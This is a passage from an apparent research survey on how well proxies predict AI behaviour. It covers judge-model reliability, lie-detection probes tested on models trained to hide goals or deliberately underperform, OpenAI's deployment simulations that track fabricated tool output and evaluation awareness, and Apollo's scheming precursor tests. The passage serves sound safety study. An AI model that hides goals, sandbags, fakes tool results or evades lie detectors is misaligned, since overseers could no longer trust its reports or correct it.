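| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 87.3% | 0.80 | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 80.0% | 0.76 | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 98.1% | 0.79 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 98.8% | 0.75 | 95.5% |
| Command A | 0.09 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined | 100% | 0.50 | 84.6% |

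Alpha is lower for advice than for violence wherever it can be calculated, but the reason differs by judge. Gemini and Haiku were less consistent on advice, as their lower raw agreement shows. Llama, Gemma and Command A had higher raw agreement on advice, but they gave nearly every advice answer the same label, so chance alone would produce most of that agreement. These three considered too few answers unsafe for the test to show whether they can reliably identify unsafe advice. Alpha can't be calculated for GPT-4o mini, which judged its own answers and gave them all the same verdict in all six languages.

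On the refusal question, Command A and Gemma each had 99.9% raw agreement on the advice answers but an alpha of 0.00. GPT-4o mini had hardly ever refused an advice request, so a judge could reach that raw agreement by always answering "no".

Haiku is an exception to the pattern. It was more reliable on advice than on violence when judging whether an answer was helpful (0.77 against 0.42), gave enough warnings (0.80 against 0.58) or explained itself (0.97 against 0.20). Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that all the judges were more reliable on violence for these three questions, which is inconsistent with their own figures for Haiku.

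Agreement between different judges varied even more by category. On the safety of the violence answers, alpha among the six judges was between 0.42 and 0.61, depending on the language. On advice it was between −0.04 and −0.01, although raw agreement was 74% to 79%. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical for every question, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Much of the disagreement on advice came from Haiku, which marked most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. On average, its safety verdicts matched another judge's only 45% of the time. But Haiku may have followed its instructions best, because the prompt listed advice in regulated fields as an example of unsafe content. Some developers use a panel of judges, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Here a majority vote would usually have overruled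 Haiku, making the panel look more reliable than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, such as more formally, more cautiously or in one or two sentences. Alpha for safety then ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Haiku. The rewrites are a less clean test than the translations because some could change the right verdict. For example, an answer cut to two sentences may have lost its explanation. Every judge became less consistent on the question about explanations.

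### Judges compared with people

Human labels can show which verdicts are right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked some of Gemini's verdicts by hand, including those on an answer that predicted a woman's credit score as 700 to 750 with no explanation or warning. Gemini had marked the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe, and the human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. A few such checks can reveal a type of error but not how common it is in each category.

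Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected human scores on a larger scale, but for legal reasoning rather than harm. They asked GPT-5.4 to assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three judge models scored how thoroughly the answers covered each of four steps in the legal test. The judge models agreed moderately with each other (alpha of 0.41), but their rank correlations with the students' average score were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judge models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

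That conclusion is too strong, because the students hardly agreed with each other beyond chance (alpha of 0.09). If one treats 0.09 as the reliability of a single student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48. Correcting for this noise raises the judges' correlations to between 0.33 and 0.69. The correction is rough, but it means that much of the apparent disagreement between the judges and the students could be noise in the students' scores. The students did usually score within one point of each other, and alpha was low partly because so many of their scores were 4 or 5.

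The results for individual steps are harder to attribute to noise. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave the lowest scores to the step on whether the restriction of speech had a legitimate aim. The students found more fault with the step on whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society, which requires the most difficult balancing. A developer who relied on the judges could therefore work on the wrong step. But the students and the judges all ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the judges would have been good enough for choosing a prompt.

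*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judge models with nine people who scored the same 300 short answers on a 100-point scale. The models scored every answer three times and repeated exactly the same score for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Noisy human scores cannot explain these low correlations, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is very high for this kind of rating. The models were also too generous, by 23 and 10 points on average. These results may not apply to stronger models, because the judges were far weaker than the best current models and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019.

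### How lie detectors work

A person can read an answer and decide whether it is harmful. Lying is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes. Researchers usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that states a falsehood it believes is mistaken but not lying.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI:

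- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation together with the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Apollo probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Its training examples are true and false factual statements, with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
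- The Did-You-Lie probe also reads activations, but only at the point where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. It looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer "yes" to each.

The researchers set the cut-offs for the last three detectors so that each would flag 1% of answers in a collection of ordinary requests.

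They first tested the detectors on models they had told to lie. Their questions came from a trivia quiz, and they kept only those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is fairly good evidence that it knew the answer. They then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order.

Across 31 models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general capability score ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. For the chain-of-thought judge, some of this trend reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning by default. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which do not, and above 0.9 on most of the others. A developer should therefore check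 whether a model reasons in writing before relying on this detector, however capable the model is.

### Models that learned to lie in training

Telling a model to lie is a convenient substitute for the case that worries safety researchers, in which a model acquires an aim during training and conceals it. To get closer to that case, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 "model organisms", models with a known fault created for study. They used two base models and seven hidden behaviours. For example, some models invented academic citations, some deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, and some treated the user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

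The base model first answered about 2,000 questions under written instructions describing the behaviour, and a second model edited the answers to fit the instructions better. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the base model on the edited answers, so that it learned to behave that way unprompted.

Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The table shows median balanced accuracy and median AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. It doesn't require a cut-off, and guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

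| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe was close to useless as a yes-or-no test on the trained models, but it ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four. Part of its failure therefore comes from the cut-off, which the researchers set using ordinary requests. A new cut-off for this category would recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding it would require labelled lies from models of this kind.

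Errors in the cut-off also affected an earlier result. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed the Apollo probe, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens (words or parts of words), but the code set the cut-off using individual token scores pooled across all the calibration answers. Setting the cut-off using whole-answer scores instead reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

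Cooney and colleagues also tested whether training caused the poor results. They prompted an untrained model with the original instructions for the gender secret, so that it told the same kind of lie without being trained to. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored about 0.5 here too, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not a model learned it in training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably explains its poor score on the trained model.

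The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this figure is partly an artefact of how the answers were selected. To make sure that the models really were lying, the researchers discarded answers whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge reads the same reasoning, so the remaining lies were the ones it could most easily catch. The models also were not instructed to keep their plans out of their reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model that conceals its aims there as well.

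### Results by type of lie

Averages over all lies can hide much larger differences. The Liars' Bench tests (Kretschmar et al., 2025) group lies by subject and by the model's reason for lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained simple probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four of these groups. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, using activations from either a fifth or two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for a probe trained on labelled examples from the same group and applied to the model's response to a follow-up question.

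| Type of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Probe trained on the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous topics | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The linear probe's average AUROC of about 0.47 is close to chance, but it hides large differences between groups. The probe worked fairly well on the model's false claims about itself. On denials of hazardous knowledge, it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. If we knew which answers belonged to that group, we could reverse their scores and get an AUROC of about 0.87. The original Liars' Bench study found a similar reversal with another model, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

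Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects something other than lying, such as dangerous content. Honest answers in this group admit to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would also score them higher than the lies.

The last column shows that the model's activations usually contain information that separates lies from honest answers, even where the general probe fails. These figures are an optimistic limit, because a probe trained within one group can use any difference between its lies and honest answers, including differences in topic. Moustafa and colleagues propose training a specialist probe for each type of lie and adding a component that chooses between them. Such a system would depend on recognising the type correctly, and might do badly on a type that nobody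 thought to include.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to build a more general detector. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and trained larger probes that can combine information from many layers and tokens. Half of the conversations contained a lie, usually one that a reader could spot from the conversation, such as a false report of what a tool had returned. The team then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

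One of these tests used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied having a hidden goal, which was a lie if it had the goal and honest if it did not. With the written reasoning removed, a false denial and an honest one could look identical. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

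These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, whose best median AUROC on trained liars was 0.75, but the better probes may not be the main reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline that asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of its possible replies. Its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of their most flexible probe. Since such a simple method does that well, the test is probably easier. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not flag, which removes many doubtful cases.

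The new probes also did well on political falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on 90 sensitive questions on which models from Chinese developers often repeat the government's position, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The target labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, the same judge whose labels for advice differed from the other judges'. The researchers used only answers that it rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deception, which makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out partly misleading answers that a detector would probably find harder.

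A larger and more varied training set seems to help, but mixing types of lie is not enough. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration, or on a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any group. Hollinsworth and colleagues found steady improvement as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 examples, though they tested on hidden sabotage by AI agents, not hidden goals.

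### When the target labels are wrong

All of these comparisons treat the target label as correct. When a detector disagrees with the label, either could be wrong, and with lies it is often hard to tell which.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a behaviour may only have memorised the denial. Llama 3.3 70B, a common base for these organisms, also gives unreliable self-reports. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions without any special training, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A study that labels lies by comparing such a model's denials with its own confessions could therefore count confusion as lying.

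Cooney and colleagues tested whether their own model organisms really held a belief by giving them tasks that required it indirectly. For example, they asked the models with a gender secret to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on whether the speaker is male or female. The models used the learned gender in 60% of such tasks on one base model and 78% on the other. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is good evidence that the behaviour went beyond the training examples, but a model that has a belief while doing one task may not have it while answering questions about itself.

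Hollinsworth and colleagues use that distinction to explain their low score on the mathematics model. They argue that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one, in which case the denial is not a lie and the probe is right. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's bad mathematics, and a separate method for interpreting activations also supported their explanation. The explanation is plausible, but researchers who correct the labels whenever a detector fails can no longer use those labels to test the detector.

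They raise the same question with a model they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged as lies 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The second result could mean that the probe missed nearly every lie to free users, or that the model was telling the truth because it has no such goal when it talks to them. The choice between these readings matters to an auditor, who would probably want to know about the goal in either case.

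Wrong labels can also come from mistakes in the source data. The Liars' Bench group on hazardous topics uses multiple-choice questions from an existing test, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of that test's questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. They had a model check the answer keys for Llama's responses, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.77. This may partly explain why even the specialist probe did relatively badly on this group. The real effect is uncertain, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may be lying even if the answer key is wrong.

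Checking labels more carefully can itself bias the test set. To prove that a model believes something it denies, researchers need a way to detect the belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can then contain only lies that some existing method can detect. It excludes lies that leave no trace in a model's reasoning or other behaviour, so a detector's measured accuracy may be too high for the models that hide their beliefs best.

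Even with perfect labels, these studies would measure only how closely the proxy and target are associated on individual items. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it might make the model more honest, or might only teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade their detectors, but they suggest contests in which one team does this and another tries to catch the lies.

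## Forecasts checked against later results: chat logs and small training runs

Sometimes people need to know the target before it can be measured. For example, a developer about to release a chatbot cannot yet count its failures in use. The developer can instead use an easily measured proxy to forecast failures in each category, then compare the forecasts with the outcomes later. The developer should record the forecasts first, since an analyst who knows the outcomes can adjust the method until it fits them. The comparison also needs a naive baseline, such as a forecast of no change, because any sensible method looks accurate when the target hardly moves.

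### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI has applied this design to several versions of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
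2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A judge model labels every reply, using a fixed prompt for each category. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

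Using one judge for both rates makes the comparison fair, but any errors that the judge makes in both places will go unnoticed.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

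The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were blind but not strictly made in advance. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, and nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April.

Across the 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling is the same size of change whether a failure is rare or common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

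| Category | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
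| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The team had planned to show that the simulation beats the naive forecast, which keeps each rate at its value for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on the average score the team had chosen beforehand. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three.

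That average score depends heavily on the most common failures. It measures how unlikely the judge's later failure count was under each forecast. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which hurt its score more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking did, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. This weighting is reasonable for someone who wants to predict the total number of incidents, but not for someone who worries most about rare and serious ones.

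It also makes the result fragile. With the registered figures, the simulation had the better average score, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). But the team had miscopied the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting that one number puts the naive forecast ahead.

The simulation did better against a second baseline, OpenAI's existing tests with challenging prompts, which are real prompts that provoked failures in earlier models. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, and in 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed the test, so it could not predict a change. Without those three cases,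 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. It therefore helps most for categories whose rates change substantially, and a developer does not know in advance which those will be.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 is easy to get

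Williams and colleagues do not report how well the naive forecast correlates with the outcomes, but one can calculate it from their rates for GPT-5.4. Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates on the log scale. The naive forecast, which is simply the previous model's rates, has a correlation of 0.87 without using any data from the new model.

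A correlation across categories mostly reflects how common each failure is, though this is an inference that goes beyond the paper's claims. Models from the same family conceal uncertainty hundreds of times in 100,000 replies and promote extremism a handful of times. Nearly all of the correlation therefore comes from differences between category means, as in the theory section, and it is little evidence of whether the simulation can be used to distinguish better models from worse ones.

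A harder test is to compare the predicted and actual changes from the previous model's rates, again in logs. Their correlation across the 20 categories is only 0.39, but it rises to 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures are probably a little too high, because noise in the previous rates affects the predicted and actual changes alike. Still, the simulation seems to contain real information about the new model, though the large error on calculator hacking hides much of it.

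### The error on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that it would become about six times less common, but it became about three times more common.

To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in actual use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared this simulation with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error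 in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the replies through different software from the real product, which they say they have since corrected. Tool use is a more lasting problem, because a model that edits files or searches the web depends on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

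Their solution is to have another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this third model, so the second figure may overstate how realistic the simulations are. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates in these sessions were also close to its real ones, which is more reassuring.

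OpenAI now uses the method in its release documents. The forecast in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new and old models, so any constant bias cancels. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The environment error, again measured by simulating a model on its own conversations, was a median factor of 1.2.

But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The same document also merges the hate and harassment categories in the challenging-prompt tests. Such changes may well be improvements, but scoring a forecast requires keeping the old measurement running until the outcome is known.

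### Whether models recognise the test

Another advantage of deployment simulation over conventional tests is that models seldom recognise it as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be a poor proxy for its behaviour in use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding and mathematics tests, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. Most of these were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified came largely from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

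This measures whether a fresh copy of the model can identify a test when asked, not whether the model was thinking about tests as it worked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. The model reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks. It explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

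Tool errors or unexpected file changes may explain the remaining differences. One reply to a forum post about the work, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests that models mention evaluation when these occur. If so, an unrealistic tool could make a model suspect it is being evaluated, as well as change what it does.

### Public conversations as a substitute for private ones

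Outside evaluators can't access OpenAI's private user conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users got free access in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

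Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, analysed five models and 19 categories and found an overall correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. They also ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the mean rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57. The second figure is more useful for comparing models because it isn't inflated by some failures being common in every model. This mean correlation is decent evidence that WildChat can distinguish between models, but it is weak evidence about any particular category, because a rank correlation based on five models is very imprecise.

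Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out long tasks, than in the other categories. The six include lying about tools, claiming to work in the background and calculator hacking. WildChat is a poor match for agent work because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

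The post and the paper report different errors for the same method. For example, the average error over the misalignment categories is a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. Sheahan and Carroll explain that, for the post, they added OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5 to the three models in the paper.

Smoothing probably matters too. If a failure never appears in 100,000 simulated replies but occurs 20 times per 100,000 in real use, the ratio of the two rates is infinite. The paper avoids this by adding half an event to every count, which makes the error a factor of about 40. The post calls its 37-fold figure a comparison of "raw" errors, which suggests they were not smoothed. The figure also cannot be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, because that average covers eight categories, including the six agent-related ones. A few categories with almost no events could easily dominate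 a comparison of raw ratios, so the 37-fold figure is better evidence that WildChat fails on agents than of the size of the failure.

Outside evaluators also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which the judge receives when it labels misalignment. In the paper, hiding the reasoning raised the average error in these categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the post, it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The developer could face the same problem if reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

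Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies, using a judge that looked for any kind of misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models in both sets of results, their ranking correlated at 0.973 with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. They are unsure whether the WildChat ranking reflects a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. Newer models tended to do better on both, so general progress could account for much of the agreement. Without the other companies' private data, nobody can tell which ranking is closer to behaviour in real use.

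### Choosing training data with small models

Developers make a similar forecast when they choose a corpus, the collection of text used to train a language model. Training a large model on every candidate corpus would cost far too much, so they train small models on each one and assume that the corpus that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one.

Developers rarely check this assumption, because they usually train only one large model, on the corpus that did best in small runs. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of every size on all 25 of their corpora. They used 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the seed determines their starting values and the order of the training text.) The target was each corpus's average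 score on ten multiple-choice tests at the largest size. The researchers counted how often the small models' results correctly predicted the better corpus in each of the 300 possible pairs.

Ranking the corpora using models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, with roughly 2% of the compute used for the largest models. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating it, but none gave better choices for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

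The 80% is an average over tests that differ enormously:

- ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less computation than the target models needed.
- MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, was also cheap to predict.
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, required much larger models.
- SocialIQA, on social situations, was hard to predict at every size.
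- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave predictions better than guessing only when the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models themselves.

Spread and noise explain much of this variation. Spread is how much the average scores differ between corpora, and noise is how much the score for one corpus changes with the random seed. For example, if one corpus is better than another by one percentage point and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each will pick the better corpus 64% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, it will do so 92% of the time. MMLU is predictable mainly because it has little noise, and ARC Easy mainly because its scores differ widely between corpora.

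*Signal and Noise* (2025) extends this work to 465 models and 30 tests. It finds that the ratio of spread to noise is highly correlated with the chance that a ranking of small models will hold for large ones. A developer can estimate this ratio on small models before paying for any large ones.

A different proxy can also make a test more predictable. Small models solve hardly any programming problems, so their scores are near zero whatever corpus they are trained on, but the probability they give to the correct solution still varies. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by this probability, the accuracy of their forecasts on two programming tests rose from about the level of guessing to 80%. The new proxy didn't help with two mathematics tests. Forecasts for those tests got above 80% only when the researchers also changed the target from the large model's correct answers to its probabilities.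 That change makes the forecast look better, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model that solves mathematics problems.

### When small training runs mislead

DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies adjust the settings to suit a corpus once they have chosen it. The proper target is therefore the best result a corpus can give after tuning, and conclusions from fixed settings may hold only for those settings.

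The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each training step. Wang and colleagues compared a well-known corpus with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. The original was better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one, so a data team using ordinary settings could have reached either conclusion.

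A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the error on the training text, and $g_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ the gradient and the curvature of the error on the validation text, which is separate text kept for testing. The change in the validation error is approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first term depends on whether training moves the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second depends on the curvature of the error in that direction. When the learning rate $\eta$ is very small, the first term dominates, and the ranking of corpora mostly reflects how well their text matches the validation text. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can reverse the ranking.

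Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This may make the small models worse, but that doesn't matter as long as they rank the corpora correctly. They tested this on 23 corpora, tuning the large models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. These figures are for the average over many kinds of text. For some individual kinds, the correlation at the usual rate was close to zero or negative, so the small models were no use for ranking corpora on those kinds, despite the moderate overall correlation.

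Neither study establishes how well the method works for current commercial models, because the largest models in both had about 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 training runs even at that size. Extending the check to much larger models would cancel most of the savings from using small runs.

### Rare events, new uses and early-warning tests

Researchers can check these forecasts only for events that happen often enough to be counted. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers can oversample the conversations most likely to contain failures and then correct for the oversampling, but they need some idea of which conversations those are.

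New kinds of use are even harder to forecast, because old conversations contain only what people asked of an old model. If a new model can run a business or control a laboratory, users will give it tasks that appear nowhere in the sample, and a larger sample of old conversations will not help. People used GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in similar ways, so good forecasts for those models are weak evidence about forecasts for a model that people use in new ways.

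The design also checks forecasts only for models that developers release. If a simulation predicts something alarming and the developer retrains the model, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The forecasts that matter most for safety may therefore be the least validated.

Evaluators often assess dangers that have not yet appeared in use with precursor tests, which measure a simpler ability that the dangerous behaviour is thought to require. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares two sets of tests. The precursor tests, from May 2024, measured whether a model can reason about itself and about what other people know. The later tests, from December 2024, measured scheming directly by giving a model a goal that conflicts with its developers' and observing whether it deceives or undermines them. Both sets had easy, medium and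 hard versions, and each of 22 models took every test 100 times.

The easy precursor tests predicted scheming scores somewhat, but the hard ones had no predictive value or were misleading. In one test, for example, a model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. In the easy version, the instructions mention the filter. In the hard version, the model has to notice for itself that something is altering its output, and even very capable models often failed to check. Many models therefore scored zero, so there was almost no variation to base predictions on. Apollo Research also looked for a precursor score that could serve as an alarm, with no model below it scheming much. The cut-offs that missed few cases were often too lenient to be of much practical use.

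The precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a measure of general capability, while the scheming scores correlated at only 0.41. One explanation is that scheming depends on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, and the precursor tests were designed to measure abilities. Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper, and the target is itself a test, not scheming in real use. The analysis was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers already had the scheming scores and could see which versions of the tests matched best.

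## Pooling many randomised experiments: cancer trials and online products

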